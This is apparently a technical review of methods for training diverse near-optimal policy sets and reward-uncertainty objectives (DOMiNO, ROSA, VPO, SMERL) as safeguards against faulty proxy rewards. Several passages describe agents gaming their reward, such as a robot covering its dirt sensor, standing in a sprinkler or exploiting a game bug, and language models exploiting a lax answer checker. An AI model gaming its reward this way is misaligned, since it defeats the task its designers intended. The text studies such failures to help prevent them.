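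A second version lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. If ℓᵢ is the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target distance, the reward becomes

(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) × φ(s, a) · (ψⁱ − ψʲ)

Policies repel each other when they are closer than ℓ₀ and attract each other when they are farther apart. At ℓ₀ the diversity reward is zero, so the policy can improve its proxy value. Zahavy and colleagues took the idea from the Van der Waals forces between atoms. Changing the exponent made almost no difference to the final results.

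A Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself during training, enforces the minimum score. Each policy i has its own multiplier λⁱ, and it learns from the reward

σ(λⁱ) × proxy reward + (1 − σ(λⁱ)) × diversity reward

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When the policy's proxy value is below αv*, λⁱ rises and the proxy counts for more. When the value is above αv*, λⁱ falls and diversity counts for more. The first policy receives only the proxy reward, and its current value serves as the estimate of v*. One neural network represents the whole set and takes the number of the policy to follow as an input.

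### Why a fixed weighting does worse

A simpler method would add the two rewards with fixed weights. Suppose A is already in the household set, and a second policy maximizes c times its proxy value plus (1 − c) times half its squared distance from A. The best choice is the charging dock if c is below about 0.34 and C if c is above that. The proxy value jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, and no weight selects B, although B is the policy farthest from A among those with a proxy value of at least 0.9.

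The jump happens because the objective is convex in ψ. Squared distance is convex, and adding the proxy value, which is linear, keeps the sum convex. A convex function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so the solution jumps from one corner to another as the weight changes gradually. A constraint can instead hold the solution at a point between corners.

Zahavy and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained ten policies to make a simulated two-legged walker stand. As they varied the fixed weight, the set switched abruptly from diverse policies that stood badly to similar policies that stood well. DOMiNO's results changed smoothly with α. SMERL, a related method that adds a diversity bonus only for near-optimal policies, could match DOMiNO but needed careful tuning of an extra weight.

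Bonuses can also reward doing the task badly. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many such methods can rank a more varied policy above one with a higher reward. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) encountered an extreme case in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective has no minimum score, and it sometimes gave the task reward a negative weight, so policies became worse at the task in order to be different. Some degenerated and could not easily recover. Their final method, RePPO, always gives the task reward a weight of one and caps the repulsion.

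Convexity also undermines the theory behind DOMiNO. An objective that is convex in the occupancies can provably be minimized by training repeatedly with the negative of its gradient as the reward, and the average of the resulting policies converges to the optimum. This method is typically used for imitation, where an agent minimizes its distance from an expert. DOMiNO maximizes distance, so the proof does not apply, and training may settle on a set that no small change improves, even if far more diverse sets exist. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, much as people train neural networks with methods designed for convex problems.

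### Walkers, dogs and the choice of α

With α = 0.9, Diverse Successive Policies found eight ways for the walker to stand, including on both legs, on either leg, with the legs spread and while stamping. In a walking task it found gaits with high knees and gaits with one leg lifted. All but one of the policies in these two tasks reached 90% of the best proxy value. A simulated dog trained repeatedly without a diversity reward always stood on four legs, but with the reward it learned several ways to stand on three. Zahavy and colleagues judged the variety only by watching the policies. One use they had in mind was giving engineers several gaits to choose from.

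DOMiNO produced similar variety with ten policies at α = 0.9 when the walker and the dog were standing or walking. The dog is a hard test, with 38 controls and 223 observed quantities. For a given α, the policies' average score was about the same regardless of the number of policies, so the multipliers worked as intended. As expected, neighbouring policies were closer together in larger sets.

Zahavy and colleagues then lowered α in steps from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowered the minimum score each policy had to reach. In most tests the policies moved farther apart as their scores fell, since a lower minimum admits more policies. This did not always happen in the walking task. The researchers suggest that there may be fewer stable ways to half-walk than to walk, and that the multipliers keep each policy's score close to the minimum instead of letting it take any higher value.

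In the household example with α = 0.5, the allowed policy farthest from A follows B in five runs out of nine and keeps the robot on its dock in the other four. It is no more careful than B and does little more than half as much cleaning. Lowering α has made the set more diverse by allowing idleness, which is unlikely to be what the designer left out of the reward. Setting α too high excludes careful policies. At α = 0.95, B no longer qualifies, and the most careful policy left follows A in half its runs.

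Because α sets the threshold as a fraction of the best value, the constraint also depends on the reward's zero point. If the designer adds 1 to the robot's reward for every step it is switched on, the policies keep their ranking, but A is now worth 2, B 1.9 and the dock 1, so the dock is near-optimal at α = 0.5. If the best proxy value is negative, no policy can satisfy the constraint. For example, if the best value is −10 and α = 0.9, a policy would need a value of at least −9.

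Hedayatian and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. They planned to discard every policy that scored below 10% of the best. But Ant earns a bonus for each step it survives, and policies that stood still with different feet on the ground passed on that bonus alone, so the researchers raised the threshold to 25% for this task. A designer would benefit from checking what a policy that does nothing would score before choosing α.

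The value of α varies widely across published experiments. Zahavy and colleagues used 0.9 for the walker and the dog but 0.7 for another two-legged body, and Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, used 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the task. Neither group derived α from an estimate of how wrong the reward might be. A designer who wants protection from a faulty proxy would need such an estimate, because α limits how much proxy value a policy may give up to behave better.

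### What the distance measures

The distance between successor features reflects only differences in the chosen features. For most of their experiments, Zahavy and colleagues used the raw positions and velocities of the joints. They also tried learned features from an inner layer of the agent's network, and measured the diversity of the resulting sets with both kinds of features. The figures are averages over 20 training runs of the standing task.

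| Features used in training | Diversity in raw features | Diversity in learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.21 | 2.14 |
| Learned | 1.01 | 2.35 |

Each set is more diverse than the other by its own measure, but the loss under the other measure is small, 17% in one case and 9% in the other. Learned features are therefore a workable substitute where raw features mean little, as with the pixels of an image. The result is less reassuring when the reward is wrong, because the network learns these features partly from the proxy reward, and that training does not require the features to capture what the proxy leaves out.

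Hand-picked features can also fail to capture the differences that matter. Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train sets of five language models on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. Four features described the style of each correct solution: the amount of Python code, mathematical typesetting and list formatting, and how often the model checked its work. The models developed distinct styles. For one base model, a simple classifier could identify which of the five had written a solution 82% of the time, compared with 41% for models trained independently and 20% for guessing. Training for diversity lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

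However, the differences were mostly in presentation and rarely in solution strategy. If such a reward had a fault, such as accepting correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, five models could all exploit the fault in the same way and still count as a diverse set because their formatting differed.

### The adaptation test

The main evidence that DOMiNO's sets are useful is a test of adaptation. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies at α = 0.9 on the walker's standing and walking tasks, then altered the simulated body or its physics. Four alterations came from a standard collection of realistic disturbances. The fifth imitated motor failure by disabling the controls of two joints for a fixed time every 50 steps.

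For each alteration, they ran every policy ten times, kept the one with the highest reward and ran it 40 more times. They divided its average reward over those 40 runs by the average reward of a single policy, which the same algorithm had trained on the original task without a diversity reward. They repeated the whole procedure for 20 training runs.

DOMiNO's set did about as well as the single policy under small alterations and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. Every method got worse in absolute terms as the alterations grew, but DOMiNO declined more slowly.

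The researchers also trained ten policies on the proxy alone and put them through the same selection, to check whether picking the best of ten would help even if the ten were nearly the same. These policies did about as well as the single policy, and all ten seemed to have learned the same behaviour, so the gain came from the diversity. Far fewer trials would also have sufficed, since about 30 in total, or three for each policy, were enough to beat the single policy.

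Another test used a different two-legged body on rough ground. The set handled stumps, pits and changes in leg shape better than the single policy did, but it made no difference on stairs.

These tests changed the dynamics but kept the reward the same. That reward was used to choose the policy, in 100 trial runs, and then to score it. The experiment therefore shows that a diverse set helps when the world changes and the designer can use a correct reward to choose again. It has little bearing on a wrong reward, because scoring trials of A, B and C by rooms cleaned would put B last.

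Later robustness tests mostly follow the same design. *AutoQD* (2025) changes the mass of a simulated body and counts how many policies in a set still earn at least 70% or 90% of the best original return. A set succeeds if some of its policies still perform well, even if many fail, which is also what coverage requires. Like the earlier tests, however, it keeps the original reward.

### When every policy ends up alike

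Lowering the optimality ratio α allows more varied policies, but training may still not find them. Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, applied DOMiNO to the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and found that all the resulting policies drove in much the same way. They did so even with α at 0.01, where a policy needed only 1% of the best policy's value to qualify.

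DUPLEX drops the Lagrange multiplier and instead multiplies the diversity reward by two factors. The first keeps the diversity reward in proportion to the task reward, and the optimality ratio now sets that proportion. At a ratio of 0.9, for instance, diversity counts for about a tenth as much as the task. The second factor shrinks the diversity reward towards zero when a policy's value falls below a chosen fraction β of the best value, so β sets a soft minimum on the policy's value.

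DUPLEX learned driving styles that were fast and different from one another, though the results come from only three training runs because each took at least a week. With β set to zero, the most diverse policies failed to finish the track in different ways. There are usually many more ways to fail at a task than to do it well, so a diversity reward without an effective minimum score will tend to produce failures.

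Leon and colleagues also tested the walker and Ant under gravity at least 40% stronger or weaker than any in training, and with a height limit 20% lower than any the agents had practised with. Lowering the height limit changed what counted as success, because the limit is part of the task. But the agent received the new limit as an input, so this tested whether it could follow a new and correct instruction.

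Braun and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when DOMiNO controlled a robot arm. In a button-pressing task, all five policies from one training run often used the same part of the arm, although a different run might settle on another part. They attribute this to good strategies being far apart. A policy that tries a new approach scores badly at first, so the multiplier increases the task's weight and the policy returns to what already works.

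Their remedy is a two-stage search. First, an evolutionary search looks for whole movements that are both different and successful, using the same constraint as DOMiNO. The second stage trains policies that can react to what happens, and draws half of its training data from the best of those movements. Across four tasks, this gave about 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method, at similar task performance. They also improved the estimate of v* by using the highest value any policy had reached so far instead of the fluctuating value of one reference policy.

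### Tests with a wrong reward

Braun and colleagues come closest to testing a faulty reward. In the button task, the robot loses reward for hitting the box around the button, and they deliberately set this penalty far too high. Pan and colleagues would call this a misweighted proxy. DOMiNO's policies all learned to avoid contact altogether, and their returns ended near zero. Policies from the two-stage method earned less than before, but all still pressed the button.

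DOMiNO's set of five policies offered no protection here, because none of them did the task. The constraint may have made this worse, since if the reference policy has learned to do nothing, v* is close to zero, and so is the minimum score the other policies must reach.

It is less clear whether the two-stage method overcame a wrong reward. Its policies earned much higher returns than DOMiNO's. If those returns include the excessive penalty, then pressing the button was still the better policy under the faulty reward, and DOMiNO's search had failed to find it. A reward that actually favoured staying away from the button would have misled both methods, since both optimize it. The test also compared whole sets of policies, without choosing one policy from each.

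The minimum standard can also come from somewhere other than the written reward. *Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) keeps DOMiNO's target distance but replaces the constraint on value with one on imitation, so each policy must visit roughly the same states as an expert in recorded demonstrations. The method learns entirely from recordings. A four-legged robot trained this way in simulation learned to get past a box by climbing over it or going round either side. When the researchers fenced off one side, several of the learned policies did better than a policy trained only to imitate.

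Errors in a written reward cannot affect a constraint based on demonstrations, but faults and omissions in the demonstrations can. Like the other robustness tests, this one changed the surroundings but kept the goal the same. Kolev and colleagues also used the correct reward after training to discard every policy that earned less than half of the expert's return.

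## Training for variety under a distribution of possible rewards

A diversity objective rewards policies for being different whether or not anyone could care about the difference, so under DOMiNO's reward the household robot learns to break things on purpose. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues introduce ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), which starts from uncertainty about the reward instead. The designer lists rewards that might be right and gives each a probability. Training then aims to make a small set of the model's answers likely to include a good one, whichever reward is right. When no single answer does well under all the rewards, the model has to vary its answers.

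ROSA trains one stochastic model, such as a language model, and treats each complete answer as a single action. The variety is therefore in the model's samples, not in separately stored policies. A person can watch a stored policy for an afternoon and then run it for years, but with ROSA they have to choose among new samples for every prompt, and sometimes none is good. This suits work such as programming, where a person can compare several drafts before using any of them. It suits a household robot less well, because the robot can't clean the same kitchen several times and keep only the best attempt.

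Drawing more samples from a randomized policy makes it behave more like a stored set of policies. The coin-tossing robot earns 0 on average when the left room is good and the right room is equally bad. If it can draw two plans and run the better one, it goes left three times out of four and earns 0.35 on average. With five draws it earns 0.66, close to the 0.71 that the stored pair of policies earns.

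### Crediting the best of several answers

For a prompt x, ROSA samples n answers from the policy π, finds the best one under each possible reward, and averages those best scores. If ρ is the designer's distribution over rewards, the objective is

J(π) = average over y₁, …, yₙ ~ π and R ~ ρ of [ max over i of R(x, yᵢ) ]

A set's score is the score of its best answer under each reward, averaged over the rewards. A set therefore scores well if each reward has at least one answer that scores well under it, even if no single answer does so under all of them.

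To improve the policy, training gives each answer credit for what it adds to the set:

credit of yᵢ under R = (best score among all n answers) − (best score among the others)

update = sum over i of [ average credit of yᵢ over the rewards ] × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The last factor is the direction in the model's parameters that makes answer yᵢ more likely. Suppose only answer 1 satisfies one reward and only answer 2 satisfies another. If the model samples one of each, both receive credit. If it samples answer 1 twice, neither copy receives credit, because the other already satisfies the first reward, whereas ordinary training would have reinforced both.

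Suppose the household robot's designer thinks there is a 70% chance that breakages don't matter and a 30% chance that each one cancels a cleaned room. If we treat each policy as one answer and draw two, the best ROSA model produces A 35% of the time and B 65%. B gets more weight even though the reward that favours it is less likely, because a household that minds breakages loses 0.426 if it has only A, while one that doesn't mind them loses 0.1 if it has only B. The model never produces C, the policy that breaks something on every step. C does no better than A under the first reward and worse under the second, so replacing it with A can only help.

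### How often the model gives each answer

The theory covers a simple case in which each reward gives 1 to its own distinct answer and 0 to everything else. If the m rewards are equally likely, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy gives each of the m answers with probability 1/m, for any n of at least 2. If the rewards have unequal probabilities q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ …, the best policy uses only the answers to the k most likely ones, with probabilities

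pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) × qᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / [ sum over j from 1 to k of qⱼ^(−1/(n−1)) ]

where k is the largest number for which pₖ is positive.

The formula follows because, at the optimum, the marginal gain is the same for every answer in use. Making answer i slightly more likely helps only if reward i is the right one and the other n − 1 samples all miss answer i, so the gain is proportional to qᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). With two samples and two rewards of probability 0.7 and 0.3, the gains are equal at p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.30, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. With five samples, the more likely answer is missing less often, so the optimum shifts toward the other one, and the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45.

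| Policy | Probability of answer 1 | Average reward of one sample | Average reward of the best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROSA, n = 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| ROSA, n = 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That is true when the rewards are equally likely, because each accepted answer then has the same average reward. In this example, however, a single sample from the ROSA model has a lower expected reward than always giving answer 1, so the variety helps only if someone picks the right sample from several.

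The optimal policy may never give the answer that an unlikely reward scores highest. If three rewards have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policy for two or three samples never gives the third reward's answer, while the optimal policy for five samples gives it 17% of the time. A designer who wants protection in case an improbable reward is right should therefore train with more samples.

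Too many samples slow learning, though, because once two samples satisfy the same reward, neither gets credit for it. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the number of samples below twice the number of rewards. They also tested a version that replaces the maximum with a smoother function, which keeps some training signal when several samples succeed.

### Entropy bonuses, diversity bonuses and averaged rewards

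An entropy bonus is the most common way to keep a policy random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and training maximizes the average reward plus β times the entropy. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, so every answer keeps some probability. Suppose 2 answers have a reward of 1 and 98 have a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, about a quarter of the samples have a reward of 0, because there are so many bad answers. A smaller β makes bad answers rarer but also magnifies small differences in reward between good answers. At β = 0.02, an answer with a reward of 1 is about 150 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.9.

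Like ROSA, maximum-entropy RL has a theory of reward uncertainty behind it. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) also proves that such training, with a suitably modified reward, maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case reward over a set of altered rewards or environments. The mathematics of the bonus determines that set, whereas with ROSA the designer chooses the rewards directly.

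GX-Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task with six rewards, weighted from 0.1 to 0.3, that agree in some situations and conflict in others. With a small entropy bonus, the policy followed the rewards with the highest weights. A large bonus spread the policy over more actions, including many that were bad under all six rewards. ROSA covered the best actions for each of the six rewards, roughly in proportion to the rewards' weights.

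Diversity bonuses have a different fault, which is that they can score a partly wrong set of answers above a fully correct one. One common kind multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other samples that differ from it. Eight copies of a right answer then score 0 in total, while four copies of it and four wrong answers score 2.29. Adding the bonus to the reward instead avoids some of these reversals but makes the outcome very sensitive to the bonus's weight.

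Averaging the possible rewards brings back the original problem, because the average is a single reward and a policy that always gives the same answer can maximize it. For the household robot, the average penalty for a breakage is 0.3, so A is worth 0.84 and B 0.9, and ordinary training keeps only B. When the rewards conflict completely, the average contains no information. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to write integers under two such rewards. One gave +1 if all the integers had the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if they all had the opposite parity. The other reversed the signs. The network learned nothing from ordinary training, with or without a diversity bonus, but with ROSA it learned to give both kinds of answer about equally often.

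A test on mathematics problems used four rewards, each accepting only correct answers in a certain length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. A user who wanted short answers could find some among the samples, although the designer had not known of that preference in advance.

### Eight judges, some of them wrong

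The most relevant experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each problem had a panel of eight judges, and each judge gave a reward of 1 to any answer that matched its target. Depending on the condition, only 6, 3 or 1 of the eight had the correct target, and the training method had no information about which. This experiment made the reward itself faulty, unlike the tests that change a robot's body or surroundings. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training in all three conditions.

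It also held up better than two pessimistic methods, which try to avoid answers that only some judges like. One rewards an answer with the lowest score from any judge, and the other subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. Working out what these methods award shows that they had little chance here:

| Correct judges | Average score of the right answer | Lowest score | Average minus standard deviation |
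|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.21 |

A nonsense answer that every judge rejects scores 0 by all three measures. If even one judge mistakenly rejects the right answer, its lowest score is also 0, the same as nonsense. When three judges are correct, or only one, subtracting the standard deviation ranks the right answer below nonsense. This kind of pessimism depends on nearly every judge approving a good answer, so it fails when most judges are wrong.

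When three judges are correct, the right answer still has the highest average score unless several mistaken judges favor the same wrong answer. When only one is correct, the right answer may tie with seven wrong ones. Ordinary training then doesn't favor the right answer over the others, but ROSA still rewards keeping it among the samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues also used problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, to test the models trained on noisy judges, without training them further. The ROSA model had the higher pass@k.

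### What pass@k assumes

Pass@k measures coverage, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. But an evaluator needs the correct answers to compute it, and a user gets that success rate only with a selector that picks a right answer whenever the samples include one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection.

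Selecting answers with an imperfect checker can give far fewer correct answers than selecting with a perfect one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 school mathematics questions, with 32 answers to each from a model of about one billion parameters. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and selecting with a perfect checker raised this to 77.2%, which equals pass@32. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered the figure to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. Taking the most common answer, without a checker, gave 45.5%.

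A checker that tested only the answer's format gave 21.3%, hardly better than picking at random. Format is a real property of an answer, but it wasn't what the user wanted, which is the usual problem with a proxy reward. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that success eventually reaches a ceiling as more samples are drawn, so extra samples don't necessarily make up for a weak checker.

In the noisy-judge experiment, the higher pass@k means ROSA's samples contained correct answers more often. A user with only the eight judges would still have to identify the correct ones.

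### Vector Policy Optimization

A designer often has several scores for each answer, even without a list of rival rewards. A program passes or fails each of its tests, for example, and most training adds the results together. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, keep them as a vector r(x, y). They draw random weights w, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, and reward a set of answers S with

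average over w of [ max over y in S of w · r(x, y) ]

This is ROSA's objective for one distribution of rewards, but the methods produce the set differently. ROSA samples its answers independently, so some may be duplicates. In Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), the model writes three answers in sequence in a single response, so it can take the earlier ones into account. All three receive the same credit. Scoring them under 100 random weightings per prompt adds almost no computation to training.

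If enough answers are allowed, the best set contains an optimal answer for every weighting. It is then a convex coverage set like those of Alegre and colleagues, but made up of answers to one prompt instead of policies.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues assume that the user's weights are known. They want variety because it helps a search find better answers under those weights, so they measure best@k, the highest score among k answers under a fixed weighting. Pass@k is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. They tested VPO on four benchmarks:

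- MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model earns separate scores for citing each relevant paragraph and for its final answer.
- In Maze, the model earns points for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. No route is short enough to visit both the gold and the diamond corners.
- EUREQA has chains of five hidden names to identify, with a score for each.
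- In ToolRL, the model calls software functions and earns scores for the format, the choice of function, and the names and values of the inputs.

The table gives best@30. GRPO, a standard training method, uses the fixed weighting here. Max@k uses the same weighting but trains for the best of several independent samples.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
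| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and its lead generally grew with the number of samples. GRPO's 30 answers to a MuSiQue question had 1.33 distinct score vectors on average, compared with 3.33 for VPO. In the maze, however, the untrained model did better than every trained one, so VPO recovered only part of the coverage lost in training. Max@k, which uses no random weights, also achieved much of VPO's improvement over GRPO on three of the benchmarks.

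Both random weights and the comparison of sets are necessary. Training single answers on random weights gave almost the same MuSiQue results as GRPO. Training sets of answers on a fixed weighting gave a best@30 of only 0.633. An alternative is to write the weights into the prompt so that the user can ask for a particular trade-off, but a maze model trained this way gave answers of the same quality whatever the weights were.

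VPO often makes a single answer worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each test gives one score, GRPO did better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

These benchmarks select and score answers by the same reward, so a high best@k doesn't show that VPO protects against a wrong one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues came closer to testing this on MuSiQue, where they also scored the models under random weightings, although GRPO had trained on the fixed one. The best of three answers averaged 0.856 for VPO and 0.830 for GRPO, a small difference given that GRPO had trained on the wrong weights for most of the test. A related method, GDPO, reached 0.850 with three times as many training samples. The test used the new weights to choose the best answer, so it assumed that the selector knew them.

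VPO did not help when the scores all measured nearly the same thing, so having many criteria offers little protection if one evaluator scores them all in much the same way. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, a single reward model gave five scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The average correlation between the scores was 0.95 for VPO's answers. VPO scored 0.700 with one answer, compared with 0.741 for GRPO, and the two were almost equal with 50 answers.

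### When the true reward is outside the distribution

In the noisy-judge experiment, every panel had at least one correct judge, so the true reward was always among those the model trained on. ROSA can keep a compromise answer that no reward ranks first if it does well enough under several of them. But neither method's objective favors keeping a good answer when another answer scores higher under every training reward, for instance because all the judges make the same mistake.

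Suppose the household robot has a policy D that cleans quietly, but cleans 5% less than A and breaks just as much. If the designer is unsure how bad breakages are but never thought of noise, every reward on the list ranks D below A. The best ROSA model never proposes D, even if the household has a sleeping baby and wants D. An entropy bonus would leave D some probability. In the earlier example with 100 answers, each apparently worthless answer has a probability of 0.25%, so 30 samples would include a particular one about 7% of the time.

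VPO can miss a good answer even when the designer has thought of every component. Suppose one answer scores (1, 0), another (0, 1) and a third (0.49, 0.49). If the two weights sum to 1, the third answer's weighted score is always 0.49, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more. A user who judges an answer by its weaker score would much prefer the third, but adding it to a set that already contains the other two doesn't improve VPO's objective. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that any method that uses only linear weightings has this limitation. ROSA can avoid it if the designer includes a nonlinear reward, such as the lower of the two scores.

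Each reward the designer adds to the list lowers the probability of the others. If eight equally likely rewards each have a different best answer, eight samples from the best ROSA model include the best answer under the true reward 66% of the time. With 100 such rewards, the figure falls to 8%, and reaching 90% would take 230 samples.

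## When a near-optimal set contains a truly good policy

ROSA and VPO protect only against rewards that the designer thought to list. A near-optimal set needs no such list, because the proxy alone determines which policies qualify. A truly good policy qualifies only if its proxy value is close enough to the best to meet the threshold. Training must then find that policy, or one that behaves much like it, among all the others that qualify.

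### A good policy just below the top score

In this example, a different cleaning robot has a sensor that measures the dirt it removes. Its proxy reward is the sensor reading. Its true reward is the dirt actually removed, minus 0.5 times the noise, minus the damage. The robot has three policies, and for now its sensor is accurate.

| Policy | Dirt removed (proxy value) | Noise | Damage | True value |
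|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.57 |

At α = 0.9, all three policies qualify. Choosing by the proxy gives the fast policy, which has a true value of 0. Choosing at random gives 0.24 on average, and someone who could judge the true value would get 0.57. This example favors random choice because neither alternative is worse than the fast policy. A diversity objective could easily add a fourth policy that cleans just as well but makes as much noise and damage as possible, say (1, 1, 1). Its true value of −0.5 would lower the random average to 0.055.

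At α = 0.95, the careful policy no longer qualifies. The quiet policy still qualifies, but a mixture is better. A robot that is careful in five runs out of eight and fast in the other three has a proxy value of 0.95 and a true value of 0.36. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the benefit gradually in this example.

The general condition for a good policy to qualify is

α ≤ (proxy value of the good policy) / (best proxy value of any policy)

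The right-hand side is the critical value of α, which is 0.92 for the careful policy. The condition assumes that the best proxy value is positive. Some methods instead allow a fixed margin ε below the best value, so the good policy qualifies if its shortfall, here 0.08, is at most ε. A margin also works with negative values, and it needs no adjustment if the designer adds a constant to the reward.

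The good policy need not be the best one under the true reward. If the designer would accept any true value of at least t, the near-optimal set only has to include the policy with the highest proxy value among those that reach t. A designer who accepts a lower t can therefore use a higher α.

### When cheating scores ten times as much

Now suppose the robot can cover its sensor, which then reports 10 units of dirt removed, while actually cleaning the floor scores about 1. The true reward still counts only dirt that leaves the floor.

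At α = 0.9, a policy needs a proxy value of at least 9, so every policy in the set must cheat. Even a policy that sometimes cleans has to cover the sensor in at least eight runs out of nine. The set could still look diverse, with one policy using a cloth, another using tape and a third parking the sensor against a wall. But even a person who judged them perfectly by the true reward would find almost nothing worth choosing.

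The fast policy qualifies only when α is 0.1 or less, and the careful one only when α is 0.092 or less. At these values, the constraint excludes very little. For example, a robot that covers its sensor in one run out of ten and sits idle in the other nine has a proxy value of 1, so it also qualifies. Zahavy and colleagues note that if the reward is never negative, setting α to 0 removes the constraint and leaves only the search for diversity. An α of 0.092 is close to that, so the search has to find careful cleaning among many forms of idleness, destruction and cheating.

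Laidlaw and colleagues tested single policies on a similar problem, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, it perceives every tomato as watered and collects a high proxy reward. A policy trained on this proxy had a true reward of 2.35, compared with 8.54 for one trained on the true reward and 5.86 for a base policy that acted at random a tenth of the time. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents scored well by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

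A designer can't calculate the critical α without knowing the good policy, but a trusted policy, such as an older controller, gives a rough estimate of it. If the trusted policy scores 0.9 and the newly trained one scores 10, any α above 0.09 excludes the trusted policy. The new policy might really be about eleven times better, but such a large gap is a good reason to inspect the new policy before building a set around its score.

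### SMERL's guarantee

The clearest theory of what a near-optimal set protects against comes from Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*. Their method, SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), trains several policies on one task so that an agent can switch between them when the task changes. Its ideal objective resembles the worst-case reward problem, but with an adversary that chooses a task M′, which may have different rewards or different dynamics:

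max over sets of policies of [ min over M′ of ( max over π in the set of π's value in M′ ) ]

The altered tasks are not available during training, so SMERL solves a different problem on the original task:

maximize I(τ; z), subject to v(π_z) ≥ v* − ε for every z

Here z is the number of a policy, and τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The mutual information I(τ; z) measures how much a trajectory tells an observer about which policy produced it. In practice, a classifier q learns to guess the policy from individual states, and the agent receives

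task reward + c × [ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing policy z in training and c sets the size of the bonus. A policy gets the bonus only while its value is within ε of v*. Kumar and colleagues estimate v* beforehand by training an ordinary agent on the task.

Their guarantee connects two sets. The policy robustness set contains every deterministic policy whose value on the training task is within ε of the best. The task robustness set contains every task M′ that meets two conditions:

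1. The best policy for M′ is within ε of optimal on the training task.
2. That policy produces the same distribution of trajectories in M′ as in the training task.

When an obstacle blocks the shortest path, a near-optimal set can still contain a truly good policy. The best route around the obstacle is only slightly longer, and a robot that takes this route moves in the same way whether or not the obstacle is there.

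By definition, the policy set contains the best policy for each task in the task set. Kumar and colleagues argue that, conversely, every policy in the policy set is the best one for some task in the task set. An agent that stored the policy set could therefore act optimally on any of these tasks once it had found the right policy. The guarantee does not cover tasks whose best policy falls more than ε short of optimal on the training reward.

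If only the reward changes, every policy produces the same trajectories as before, so the second condition always holds. The first is then the coverage condition, applied to the policy that is best under the true reward. Kumar and colleagues prove the converse by altering the dynamics, but changing the reward is enough to prove it. Any near-optimal deterministic policy becomes optimal under a reward of 1 for doing what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. Any of these rewards could be the true one, so a designer who knows nothing more about the true reward has no grounds for discarding any of these policies.

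The guarantee covers only the best policy for the new task, which is more than a designer needs. Suppose the cleaning robot could also use a soft brush, removing 0.7 units of dirt with no noise or damage. This policy has the highest true value, 0.7, but its proxy value is too far below the best one to qualify at ε = 0.1. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, although the set still contains the careful policy, with a true value of 0.57.

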